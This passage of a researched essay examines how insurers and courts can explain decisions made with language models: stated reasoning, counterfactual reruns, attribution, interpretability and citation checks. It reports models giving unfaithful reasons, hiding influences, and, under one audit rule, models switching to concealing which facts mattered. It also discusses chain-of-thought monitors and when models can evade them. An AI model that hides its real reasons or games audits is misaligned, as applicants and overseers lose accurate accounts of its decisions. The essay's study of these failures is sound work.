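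Stated reasons also deserve more trust when the model cannot do the task without writing them out. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, makes this case. A simple hint can influence an answer without appearing in the stated reasons, but a model that needs several written steps to reach a result must write them down. Suppose the tool has to work out the months since each hospital admission, look up a loading for each in the guidelines and add the loadings. If the model cannot do this without writing out the steps, the written figures determine the total, and an underwriter can check them.

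The provider can test whether a tool needs its working by running it on old files with the working switched off. If the recommendations hardly change, the working was not necessary. This defence may weaken with time, since Davies and Bearman report that GPT-6 Astra can complete many more tasks without any working than earlier models could. Even necessary working can be incomplete. The model might add the loadings correctly, reach a borderline total, and then recommend refusal because of the depressive episode without giving that reason.

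There is also direct evidence that models can report what drives their choices. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary characters. One character chose between flats, for instance, on five attributes such as ceiling height. Each attribute i had a random weight ωᵢ between −100 and +100, and the character preferred the option o with the larger total

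ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + ω₃o₃ + ω₄o₄ + ω₅o₅.

The models saw the choices but not the weights. The researchers estimated the weights each model used from its new choices, and separately asked the model to state them. The correlation between stated and estimated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect match. The original models could not guess the weights without this training, so common sense does not explain the result. After further training on examples of accurate reports, the correlations rose to about 0.75 for characters whose weights had not appeared in those examples. Reports about preferences the models had not been trained to have also improved, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

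Other work supports this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training that made models' working more informative, largely restoring this quality in models that had lost it and improving it in others. Davies and Bearman also cite a study by Mayne and colleagues of 18 leading models, which found that models' explanations of themselves help to predict their behaviour.

Self-reports are therefore somewhat informative, and a provider could train a model to give better ones. But a correlation of 0.75 accounts for only about 56% of the variation in the weights (0.75² ≈ 0.56). Plunkett's models also weighed just five numbers in a simple sum, whereas a medical file contains hundreds of facts whose importance depends on one another. The researchers could tell how accurate the reports were only because they had measured the weights independently, and an insurer that wants to rely on its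 tool's self-reports would have to do the same.

### Whether the law asks less of people

People also give reasons that leave out what influenced them. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed the evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None of them named its position as a reason, and almost all denied it when the researchers suggested it. This was a planted-cue test on people, and the result was much the same as for language models. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the highest correlation measured between the weights people say they give to different factors and the weights they actually give them is about 0.80, close to that of the trained models.

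Judges can also be influenced by factors they don't give as reasons in their judgments. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) cites research in which approving one asylum case made judges less likely to approve the next, and other research in which judges favoured members of their own ethnic group.

In one respect, the law requires less of people than of machines. An underwriter who refuses an applicant without using any software does not have to explain the "logic involved" under the GDPR, because Article 15(1)(h) concerns automated decisions. A judge must give reasons, but an appeal court normally asks whether those reasons support the result, not whether they caused it. John Zerilli and colleagues objected to this difference in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making: Is There a Double Standard?* (2019), arguing that it is unrealistic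 to demand more insight into a machine than anyone can have into a person.

In some cases, however, the law requires more than a person's stated reasons. Under EU rules against discrimination by sex or ethnic origin in services, once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the insurer has to prove that it did not discriminate. The underwriter's sincere belief that the reason was medical may not be enough.

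A stricter standard for models is also easier to justify than Zerilli and colleagues allow. An insurer can cheaply run a model again with the depressive episode removed from the application, but it can't make an underwriter forget the applicant and assess her afresh. A bias in the model can also affect every applicant, while one underwriter's prejudice affects only the applications she handles. And people can answer questions about their decision, reconsider it and take responsibility for it. A strict standard could drive insurers back to human decisions that nobody explains, which would not help applicants either. That is a good argument for asking more of human underwriters, but it only weakly supports accepting untested reasons from a model.

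Courts are a partly separate case. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that a legal outcome's legitimacy depends on being able to reconstruct the reasoning and authority behind it. A judge can supply that authority by independently adopting a drafted argument, but an after-the-fact explanation of the model's behaviour cannot. The draft may still favour one side for unstated reasons. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether the advocate's skill and the order of the arguments affect which side a model favours. A court could test its own tool for the effect of order by swapping the parties' submissions.

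### What stated reasons prove under "actually applied"

Under the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, the controller must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied". How much the model's own text can support such an explanation depends on what the insurer says in its letter.

| Statement in the letter | Do the model's stated reasons prove it? |
|---|---|
| "The tool gave your asthma as its reason." | Yes, if the log contains the complete output |
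| "Your file records a hospital admission for asthma." | No, but the file does |
| "The tool calculated an extra premium of 75%." | Largely, if someone has checked the written steps and the tool needs them to reach the figure |
| "The tool recommended refusal because of your asthma." | No; someone must test whether the asthma made a difference |
| "Your depression played no part." | No; leaving something out of the reasons is very weak evidence that it had no influence |
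| "The tool does not take sex into account." | No; this needs tests on many files |

An applicant most needs the last three statements. A model can write all three fluently, but they need testing, as does any counterfactual it writes.

A model's stated reasons are better evidence against an insurer than for it. If the working includes the sentence "psychiatric history, so caution is advisable", the applicant has good grounds to suspect that her depression affected the decision, even if the final answer mentions only asthma. The insurer cannot rebut that suspicion by pointing to the final answer, because final answers in Young's experiment left out most of the influences acknowledged in the working. Before sending the letter, the insurer should therefore obtain and read the fullest version of the working that the vendor will supply.

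When an underwriter really made the decision, the model's stated reasons can also help explain her part in it. If she read the paragraph about asthma, checked the hospital letter and agreed, then asthma is why she approved the refusal, as far as anyone can explain their own decision. But her reason does not explain why the model recommended refusal. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, the insurer may have to explain both, and it should not present the underwriter's reason as the model's.

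## Testing what changed the result, and looking inside the model

In the asthma example, rerunning the model on edited copies of the file revealed an influence missing from its stated reasons. An insurer can run such tests even on a rented model, because they only require sending text and reading the reply.

### Changing one fact and counting refusals

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed explaining an automated decision by naming a change, ideally the smallest, that would have led to a different decision. In its example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and explains that it would have granted the loan at £45,000. The customer learns how the decision depended on facts about her, and the bank doesn't have to disclose how its algorithm works. Wachter and colleagues wanted companies to give such explanations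 for favourable decisions too, and even for decisions in which a person took part. The law does not require that much, but in paragraph 62 of *Dun & Bradstreet* the court accepted that an explanation of this kind can be enough for profiling.

A scoring formula always gives the same result for the same data, so one comparison is enough. A language model's recommendation can vary between runs, so the insurer has to run it many times on both versions of the file and compare the refusal rates. If the model recommends refusal in k₁ of n₁ runs on the original and in k₂ of n₂ runs on the changed copy, the rates are p₁ = k₁/n₁ and p₂ = k₂/n₂. The difference and its standard error are

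d = p₁ − p₂

SE(d) = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

The standard error measures how much d would typically vary if someone repeated the whole experiment. The range from d − 1.96 × SE to d + 1.96 × SE contains the true difference in about 95% of such experiments.

Suppose an applicant smokes. The model recommends refusal in 46 of 50 runs on her file, and in 9 of 50 runs on a copy that describes her as a non-smoker (the numbers are invented). The refusal rates are 0.92 and 0.18, a difference of 0.74. The standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08/50 + 0.18 × 0.82/50) ≈ 0.067, which gives a margin of 0.13. Smoking therefore caused a large increase in the refusal rate, somewhere between 0.61 and 0.87.

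Fifty runs are plenty for an effect of that size. If both rates are close to one half, however, fifty runs of each version leave a margin of about 0.20, and halving the margin takes four times as many runs. The formula also fails when a rate is close to 0 or 1. A version with no refusals in 50 runs adds nothing to the standard error, although a model that recommends refusal 5% of the time would produce that result in about one experiment in thirteen. If the insurer has set its model to give repeatable outputs, fifty runs on one text provide no more information than a single run, so the insurer has to vary something harmless, such as the phrasing of the edit.

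The method works on real models. In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), AI agents looked for unexpected behaviour in language models and investigated it by editing the prompts. In 26 of 30 replies, one model gave the wrong range for the numbers that a short piece of code would produce. When the agent renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 replies. The original names had caused the mistake, which nobody could have established by reading the model's answer.

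Small differences in refusal rates are harder to explain to an applicant. If removing a depressive episode from her application lowers the refusal rate from 60% to 45%, the episode made refusal more likely, but nobody can tell whether it changed the outcome of the run the insurer relied on. The insurer could truthfully write that the episode counted against her and that chance also played a part. It should also consider whether to rely on a recommendation that the model reverses in four runs out of ten.

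### How an edit can spoil the test

A medical file usually records the same fact in several places. The application form may have "smoker: yes", while a doctor's note mentions twenty cigarettes a day, a prescription lists nicotine patches and an X-ray request gives smoking as the reason. If the insurer changes only the form to test whether smoking affected the decision, the applicant seems to have lied about smoking, and the model may recommend refusal for that reason. The refusal rate would then barely fall, and the insurer would wrongly conclude that smoking didn't matter.

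Changing every mention creates a different problem, because the new file may describe an unlikely person, such as a lifelong non-smoker with a heavy smoker's lungs. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) discusses this problem in credit decisions. If a tester changes an applicant's race but keeps a postcode where few people of the new race live, the result may describe a person rarely found in the real population. The paper instead compares applicants with real people from the other group whose finances are similar. This method suits a search for bias across many applicants, but it is less useful for explaining one refusal, because two real medical files differ in hundreds of ways. For a single applicant, it is more practical to follow Wachter and colleagues and change several related facts together so that the case stays realistic. The insurer must then describe the whole change, for example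 "if you had never smoked and your lung tests had been normal".

Deleting a fact can also give a different result from replacing it. The model might treat a file that doesn't mention smoking as incomplete, but rate one that says "non-smoker" as lower risk. An applicant who wants to correct a mistake needs to know the effect of the corrected entry, so the insurer should test by replacing a wrong diagnosis with the right one where it can.

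Small changes in wording can also change the result. In one case that Karvonen and colleagues investigated, a model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the user had written "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted", it remained a comedy. In a medical file, "denies smoking" and "non-smoker" might likewise have different effects. The standard error measures only the chance variation between runs on one text, so it does not include the effect of wording. Running five phrasings ten times each is therefore more informative than running one phrasing fifty times.

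Testing one fact at a time can also miss facts that matter, because either of two facts may be enough to produce the same result. Suppose a model recommends refusal whenever a file contains either severe asthma or a recent depressive episode, and an applicant has both. Removing only one of them doesn't change the recommendation, so neither would appear to matter. The insurer can catch many such cases by also removing facts in pairs. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, because the number of combinations doubles with each added fact, and ten facts already have 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

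Two checks catch many bad edits. A colleague who hasn't seen the original can read the changed file and report whether the applicant smokes and whether anything looks odd. The insurer can make an irrelevant change, such as a new street address for the clinic, and check that the refusal rate stays about the same. If the rate changes a lot, the results from other edits are unreliable.

### Which facts to test, and what it costs

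Testing only the facts that the model gave as its reasons can miss the fact that changed the result. In the asthma example, the insurer would have learned from such a test that the asthma made no difference, but not that the depressive episode did.

Choosing tests this way does more harm if the provider also uses the results to train or score the model. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that reports how much each fact mattered and loses points when a test result differs from its report. Every test contains some random error, so even an honest report loses points on average for each fact tested. If the checker tests only the facts that the model reports as important, the model scores highest by reporting that no fact mattered. When Zhang and colleagues explained the scoring to commercial models, the models almost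 always switched between hiding and honest reporting when the checking rule changed. They propose choosing some of the facts to test without regard to the report.

Testing many facts produces false alarms. If twenty facts have no influence, one will on average still seem to have an effect at the 95% level. The insurer should repeat any surprising result with fresh runs before it writes to the applicant. It could also ignore small effects. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as changing a behaviour only if the behaviour's rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as making no difference if the rate moved by 15 points or less.

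Testing ten facts in a forty-page document would cost roughly $75, before any output. Forty pages contain perhaps 20,000 words, or 27,000 tokens, so one run costs about 14 cents at $5 per million input tokens, the price Karvonen and colleagues give for Anthropic's Claude Opus. Fifty runs on the original and fifty for each fact make 550 runs. A life insurer can afford that for a refusal, and it can spend less by trying each fact ten times and repeating only the promising tests. The model under test must be the one that assessed the applicant, but another model can plan and make the edits. Karvonen and colleagues paid about $1–2 for a complete investigation, usually of much shorter texts, and found that cheaper investigating models also worked.

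### From one applicant to many

Fifty runs can be enough to detect a large effect in one file, but they are too few to detect a small bias. The loan experiments on sex and religion found differences of about two to four percentage points. With refusal rates near one half, an insurer would need about 4,800 runs of each version to measure a difference to within two points. Testing a single applicant's file is also the wrong way to look for such a bias, because the effect may vary from file to file.

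Researchers therefore run such tests on many cases. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) audits mortgage decisions by comparing a model's approval rates for Black and White applicants at each level of credit score. It also checks that approvals rise with credit score, since a model that ignored creditworthiness could treat both groups equally and still be useless. The model must answer with only "A" for approval or "B" for denial, and the researchers read the scores it gives the two letters to see how close each decision was. But a tool that normally reasons at length before answering may behave differently when it has to answer immediately.

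*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) combines the two levels. Its audit neutralises details that could reveal a protected characteristic and checks whether each decision changes. An insurer could do the same with the files of past applicants. If removing old depressive episodes from 200 files changed the recommendation in 120, that would be evidence of a general principle.

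### Asking the model what would have changed its answer

Running edited files through a model takes effort, whereas a model will readily produce an answer when asked which change would have led to acceptance. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested how often such answers are right. The researchers gave seven models simple tasks, such as predicting heart disease from a person's age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible cases, so they could collect a model's prediction for every case and find the smallest change that would have reversed it.

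When Mayne and colleagues asked for a change that would reverse the prediction, the models usually gave one that worked but was far larger than necessary. To raise the predicted price of a house, OpenAI's o3 chose the biggest house in the dataset in 46% of cases. On average, the models found the smallest sufficient change 2.9% of the time. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, that figure rose to 14.9%, but many of the suggested changes no longer worked. In a task about predicting income, the share that worked fell from 97% to 36%.

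Both mistakes would harm an applicant. "You would have been accepted if you were 25 and had no medical history" may be true, but it gives her nothing to contest. "You would have been accepted with slightly lower blood pressure" may lead her to undergo months of treatment and then be refused again. Unstable predictions do not explain the errors, because when the researchers reworded the income task in 50 ways, the model they tested changed its predictions only in cases near the borderline. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, also found that models' predictions often disagreed with their own counterfactuals.

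These models are no longer current, and training can help. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on the results of thousands of edits. The trained models predicted the effects of new edits much better than before, and about as well as a stronger model that read the same conversations. But in a further test, a different model trained on the same results did equally well. This suggests that the models had learned how the tested model tends to behave, which an outsider could also learn, rather than how to observe themselves. An insurer that can run the edited file gains little from even a good prediction of the result.

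### Dividing the result among the facts

Attribution methods score each fact by how much it contributed to the result. The best-known methods use Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a joint gain fairly among the players of a game. Here the players are the facts in the file. The method adds the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and measures how much each one raises the refusal rate. A fact's score is its average increase across all the orders.

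With two facts, the calculation needs four versions of the file. The rates here are invented.

| Conditions in the file | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 5% |
| Asthma only | 15% |
| Depressive episode only | 55% |
| Both | 95% |

Adding asthma first raises the rate from 5% to 15%, or 10 points. Adding it after the depressive episode raises the rate from 55% to 95%, or 40 points. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 25 points. The episode adds 50 points if it comes first and 80 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 65 points. The two values add up to the full 90-point rise from 5% to 95%.

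Shapley values give credit to each fact even when another fact would produce the same result on its own. If either condition alone always led to refusal, removing one at a time would have no effect, but each would have a Shapley value of 50 points. The full calculation tests every combination of facts. Zhang and colleagues rule it out because ten facts with 50 runs per combination would take 51,200 runs. Popular tools such as SHAP and LIME therefore use shortcuts and estimates.

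A Shapley value also doesn't measure how much a particular change would affect the applicant's refusal rate, which is what she most wants to know. If the asthma diagnosis was a mistake, correcting it lowers the rate by 40 points, from 95% to 55%. The Shapley value of 25 doesn't correspond to any change she could make.

Different attribution methods often give different scores for the same result. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) applied four methods to one person's result from a model with 12 inputs. One method gave a large weight to the first input, while another ranked the ninth as most important. A single method's scores can also change with the comparison group. If an insurer compares a 60-year-old applicant with all its customers, her age may seem to explain the refusal. If it compares her with other 60-year-olds,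 her age explains nothing and her blood pressure may get the highest score. In a small example from the paper, changing the group moved almost all of the attribution from one input to another.

They also trained a model on randomly assigned answers, so that it had nothing real to learn, and its attributions looked much like those of a properly trained model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such results to a study in which a brain scanner seemed to detect social emotions in a dead fish. It reports that attribution and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks. A convincing chart of scores is therefore weak evidence that the method has found anything.

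With a language model, the user of an attribution method also has to decide what counts as one fact in a forty-page file, whereas a credit score has a fixed list of inputs. Three letters about asthma could count as one fact or three, and the attribution scores would differ.

### When the explainer has an interest in the outcome

Bordt and colleagues argue that explanation methods are unsuitable when the parties' interests conflict, as when a refused applicant wants to contest a decision and the insurer wants it to stand. If several defensible methods give different answers, the insurer can choose the one that is hardest to challenge, and nobody can prove the choice wrong because no single correct attribution exists. Counterfactuals also leave room for choice. In a German credit dataset with 20 features per person, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each individual. An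 insurer could truthfully tell an applicant that lower blood pressure would have changed the result, without mentioning that removing her psychiatric history would have changed it too.

They conclude that an examiner who can query the system should ignore the company's explanations and test the system directly. That is good advice for an authority, but the applicant can't query the model. Since Dun & Bradstreet, the insurer has had to explain an automated refusal to her, whatever its interests.

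The objection is also stronger against attribution than against counterfactual tests. An attribution score depends on the method chosen, whereas "46 refusals in 50 runs" is a measurement that an inspector with the log and access to the same model can repeat. The insurer can still select which measurements to report, but a rule can limit that. The Bayreuth court ordered the credit agency to disclose what the score would be without each item of data, so the agency could not choose which results to report. An insurer could likewise fix its list of tests before running them and keep every result for the authority.

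Bordt and colleagues accept that attribution is useful where everyone involved wants the same thing. This is true of a provider looking for faults in its own tool, which could use a high score for an irrelevant fact to decide where to run a proper test.

### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers study the network's internal parts to find out how it computes an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) introduced one of their main techniques, the attribution graph. Researchers train a replacement for parts of the network. The replacement gives nearly the same results but consists of units that are easier to understand. For a given prompt, they trace which units influence which others and draw the connections as a graph.

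Anthropic used such graphs to study how one of its Claude models adds 36 and 59. One path in the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described the method taught in school, carrying the 1. In this case, researchers could compare the stated reason with at least part of the actual calculation, and the two did not match.

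This method is far from able to analyse an underwriting file. Anthropic reports that even on short, simple prompts it captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that some of what it shows may come from the tools rather than the model. Analysing one prompt took a few hours.

In 2026 several groups returned to studying the network's own neurons, the small calculating units inside each layer. Researchers had mostly given up on them because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that tracing a computation through neurons takes no more units than tracing it through specially trained replacements. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata gives a rough estimate that about 90% of the neurons in one open model have one main job when positive and negative signals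 are counted separately. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the figure depends on what counts as one job. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that short descriptions of neurons can predict when they will be active.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons contribute to a model's output. One neuron adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a model usually spreads a single fact over many neurons.

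Single neurons are therefore becoming easier to understand, but a recommendation depends on a great many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions nearly as good. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, and the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. To explain a refusal, someone would have to trace these neurons across tens of thousands of tokens and then summarize the result in a few sentences.

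The most relevant evidence for insurers comes from Karvonen and colleagues, who gave an AI agent a model's conversation and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools that translate the network's internal activity into words or concepts, but none of the tools improved the predictions. The tools usually detected both the relevant fact in the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. For one tool, only 0.6% of the relevant outputs stated that one caused the other. In an insurance case, such a tool might show that "depression" was active in the network while it wrote "decline". That would be expected if the file mentions depression, but the applicant needs to know whether the mention of depression changed the decision.

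An insurer that only rents access to a model cannot use these methods, because they require the numbers inside the network while it runs, and usually its parameters, but the vendor returns only text. The insurer also can't assume that published findings apply to the model it rents. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the labs knows whether the neuron results hold for models whose design is secret. The vendor could run the analysis itself, but the AI Act doesn't require it to.

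An insurer with its own copy of an open model could use interpretability tools to get ideas about what to test, but even this advantage is uncertain. Karvonen and colleagues reviewed four published cases in which researchers had used such a tool to find the cause of a model's strange behaviour, and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

Developers have more use for these methods, because they have full access to the model and sometimes face questions they cannot answer by editing the prompt. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding the network. It now focuses on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting problems that a model does not mention in its written reasoning. If that work succeeds, vendors may be able to tell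 insurers more about their models.

### The methods under the GDPR test

| Part of the test | Counterfactual test | Attribution scores | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data used | Good for the facts tested; others may also have mattered | Good, if the list of facts is complete | Weak; a concept can be active without affecting the result |
| Procedure and principles | Explains one result; general principles need tests on many files | Ranks the facts for one result, but the ranking depends on the method | Best in theory; at present only fragments of the procedure |
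| Truth | Strong, with enough runs and a clean edit | Doubtful, since defensible methods disagree | Partial, and sometimes an effect of the tools |
| Intelligibility | Good; one sentence is enough | Fair; "25 points" needs explaining | Poor for anyone but a specialist |
| Usefulness for contesting | Good, if the insurer reports every important fact | Fair; shows what counted, but not which correction would help | Poor for the applicant; may help an authority's expert |

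A counterfactual test comes closest to what the GDPR requires, but it doesn't show whether the model treated the depressive episode as a risk in itself or as a sign that the asthma was worse than it looked. The applicant can contest the refusal without knowing which. An insurer that wants to know has to test other edited versions of the file, such as one with the depressive episode and no asthma.

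## Designing the tool so that its reasons can be checked

Testing the tool on edited files shows what changed a recommendation, but the insurer has to repeat the work for every refusal. The insurer can avoid much of this by giving the language model only tasks whose output a person can check. The model can retrieve and cite sources, extract facts to which ordinary software then applies written rules, or put into words a result that a simple scoring model has calculated.

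### Retrieval with citations

In a tool like the law firm's research assistant, retrieval usually works as follows.

1. Software splits legislation and judgments into passages and indexes them.
2. When a lawyer asks a question, the software searches the index for passages with the same words or a similar meaning.
3. It numbers the best few passages and adds them to the model's input.
4. The model writes an answer with a passage number after each statement, and the software turns the numbers into links.

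Some tools have the model answer first and then search for passages that fit the answer. Citations to those passages cannot show where the answer came from, because the model did not have the passages when it wrote the answer.

A lawyer who follows a link can check whether the passage supports the statement, but not whether the model relied on it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call the first property correctness and the second faithfulness. They count a citation as faithful only if the passage was among those retrieved, supports the statement and causally influenced it. A model that gives Berlin as the capital of Germany may have learned this in training and then cited whichever passage mentions Berlin.

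Wallat and colleagues tested for this with Command R+, a model that Cohere built for retrieval, using questions that Wikipedia can answer. They took a short phrase for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. When the phrase reappeared in the answer, the model cited the altered passage for it in 12% of cases if they had picked that passage at random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. They concluded that the model often generates an answer first and then cites a passage with matching words.

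The 57% figure comes from one deliberately misleading test on one model, so it does not measure the share of all citations that are unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with an added control and found that about one citation in seven was unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions. Training that rewarded models for correct answers did not lower the rate.

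An insurer can test whether its tool relies on the passages it cites. Suppose the tool recommends refusal and cites a guideline to decline anyone admitted to hospital for asthma in the past 12 months. The applicant was admitted nine months ago, so the guideline supports the recommendation. The insurer can change "12 months" to "six months" in the retrieved passage and rerun the model. If the model still recommends refusal, the time limit did not produce the result. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proposes a simpler test for compliance tools, in which the cited paragraph is removed to see whether the determination changes.

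The law firm can usually do without such tests, but the life insurer needs them. It has to explain the procedure "actually applied", and a citation can fit the recommendation without showing how the tool reached it.

### How often legal research tools are wrong

The best-known error is a citation of a case that does not exist. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. A database cited in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) lists more than 2,000 court decisions since then involving fabricated material, most of them about people without a lawyer. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports 2,203 court matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. More people now use these tools, so the increase does not show that the tools are getting worse. An invented case is also the easiest error to catch, because a lawyer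 who looks it up will not find it.

Legal tools that use retrieval still hallucinate, although some vendors advertised theirs as free of hallucinations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. In an example quoted in LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?*, Lexis+ AI described a rule as good law and cited the case that had overruled it. The case was real and the link worked, so only someone who read the judgment would have noticed the error.

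Both companies have since released new products, but errors continue. In April 2026 a US appeals court found mistakes in a brief prepared with Thomson Reuters' newer CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's extract from the same article.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent test of commercial tools. The team asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a US state's unemployment-insurance law contains a particular provision, and compared the answers with a survey by government lawyers. Some of the team had helped develop STARA, a research tool.

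| Tool | Correct answers | Existing provisions found |
|---|---|---|
| Answering "yes" every time | 50% | 100% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 87% |
| STARA, after correcting the lawyers' survey | 92% | 89% |

Westlaw AI answered "yes" far too often. For Alaska, it answered that the law allows food-stamp debts to be deducted from unemployment benefits, but the provisions it cited, though real, cover other kinds of recovery. Lexis+ AI missed most of what it should have found, and 12 of 24 answers changed when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty.

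The last row of the table shows that people make mistakes too. Of STARA's 181 apparent false alarms, 135 were real provisions that the government lawyers had overlooked. Afane and colleagues could check them because STARA cited the exact provision each time. They did not recheck all the commercial tools' answers, so those tools' scores may be slightly too low. In a sample of three questions, however, only 5 of Westlaw AI's 47 apparent false alarms were correct. Westlaw AI also accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to shorten the background they supplied.

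In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI found that legal AI products and ChatGPT answered research questions more accurately than lawyers did (LawNext, *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*, 2025). Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and another vendor, vLex, withdrew before publication, so the result is weak evidence about the products that many firms use.

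*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight combinations of search method and model on questions about the GDPR and Luxembourg's civil code. Depending on the combination, 8% to 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the reference material did not support. The best system on the GDPR questions used GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced. About 1.5% of its claims were unsupported, but its answers averaged 18 claims each, so 20% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim. That share rose to 36% with the same model and a different search method.

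Das and colleagues also asked questions with a false premise, such as how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. It doesn't, but many systems answered as if it did. A lawyer who misremembers the law may therefore get an answer that repeats her mistake and cites sources for it.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a source must support the claim for the right jurisdiction, date and type of proceeding, so opening the links is not enough to check an answer. STARA, for instance, cited a Michigan formula that is still in the state's code but applies only to benefit years that began before October 2000.

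Reading the cited passages cannot reveal what the search missed. If the tool never retrieved the leading case against the client, the advice may be wrong even if every citation in the answer is sound, so the lawyer also has to run an ordinary search. Retrieval with citations suits the law firm best because lawyers are trained to do this. It also helps the judge if each factual statement in the draft links to a page of the case file, but the links do not explain why one witness's account was preferred to another's.

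### Extracting facts and applying written rules

In the second design, the model only fills in a fixed list of facts from the file, each with a page reference, and an ordinary program applies rules to those facts to reach a result. The program records every rule it uses, so the record faithfully explains how it got from the facts to the result. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) contrasts this with a model's written reasoning, whose connection to the answer is much less certain.

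Programmers have written law in this form since at least 1986, when Marek Sergot and colleagues turned the British Nationality Act into a program in Prolog, a language made for rules and facts. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) describes a newer language, Catala, which follows the way statutes state a general rule and then its exceptions. The work was slow because people had to write every rule and enter every fact, but language models can now help with both.

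A clause on fertility treatment shows the process. It comes from a student health plan studied by Kant, Nabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning*. To use her own eggs, a patient needs a level below 19 in a blood test for the hormone FSH. From the age of 39, she must have had a test in the previous six months. From 40, all her tests count and not just the latest. Leaving aside an exception for early menopause, the rule is:

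- latest level < 19, **and**
- age < 39 **or** latest test no more than 6 months old, **and**
- age < 40 **or** every level since age 40 < 19.

Here is the second line applied to an invented patient.

| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| Policy text | From age 39, the patient needs a test from the previous six months |
| Rule | Age < 39, or latest test no more than 6 months old |
| Facts from the file | Age 39 (page 1); treatment on 1 October 2028 (page 2); latest test on 7 March 2028, level 12 (page 6) |
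| Result | Not covered; the test was almost seven months old |
| Reason in the letter | "Your plan requires a test from the six months before treatment. Your latest test was on 7 March." |

The letter is short and true, and it tells the patient what to dispute or correct. The insurer found the reason without rerunning the tool. The insurer can also state the general principle, which a counterfactual test on a single file cannot establish.

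When Kant and colleagues had GPT-4o write this rule, it left out the six-month condition, so its version would have covered this patient. OpenAI's o1 included the condition. Anyone who compares GPT-4o's code with the clause can see that a line is missing, and the insurer can fix the code once for all future patients.

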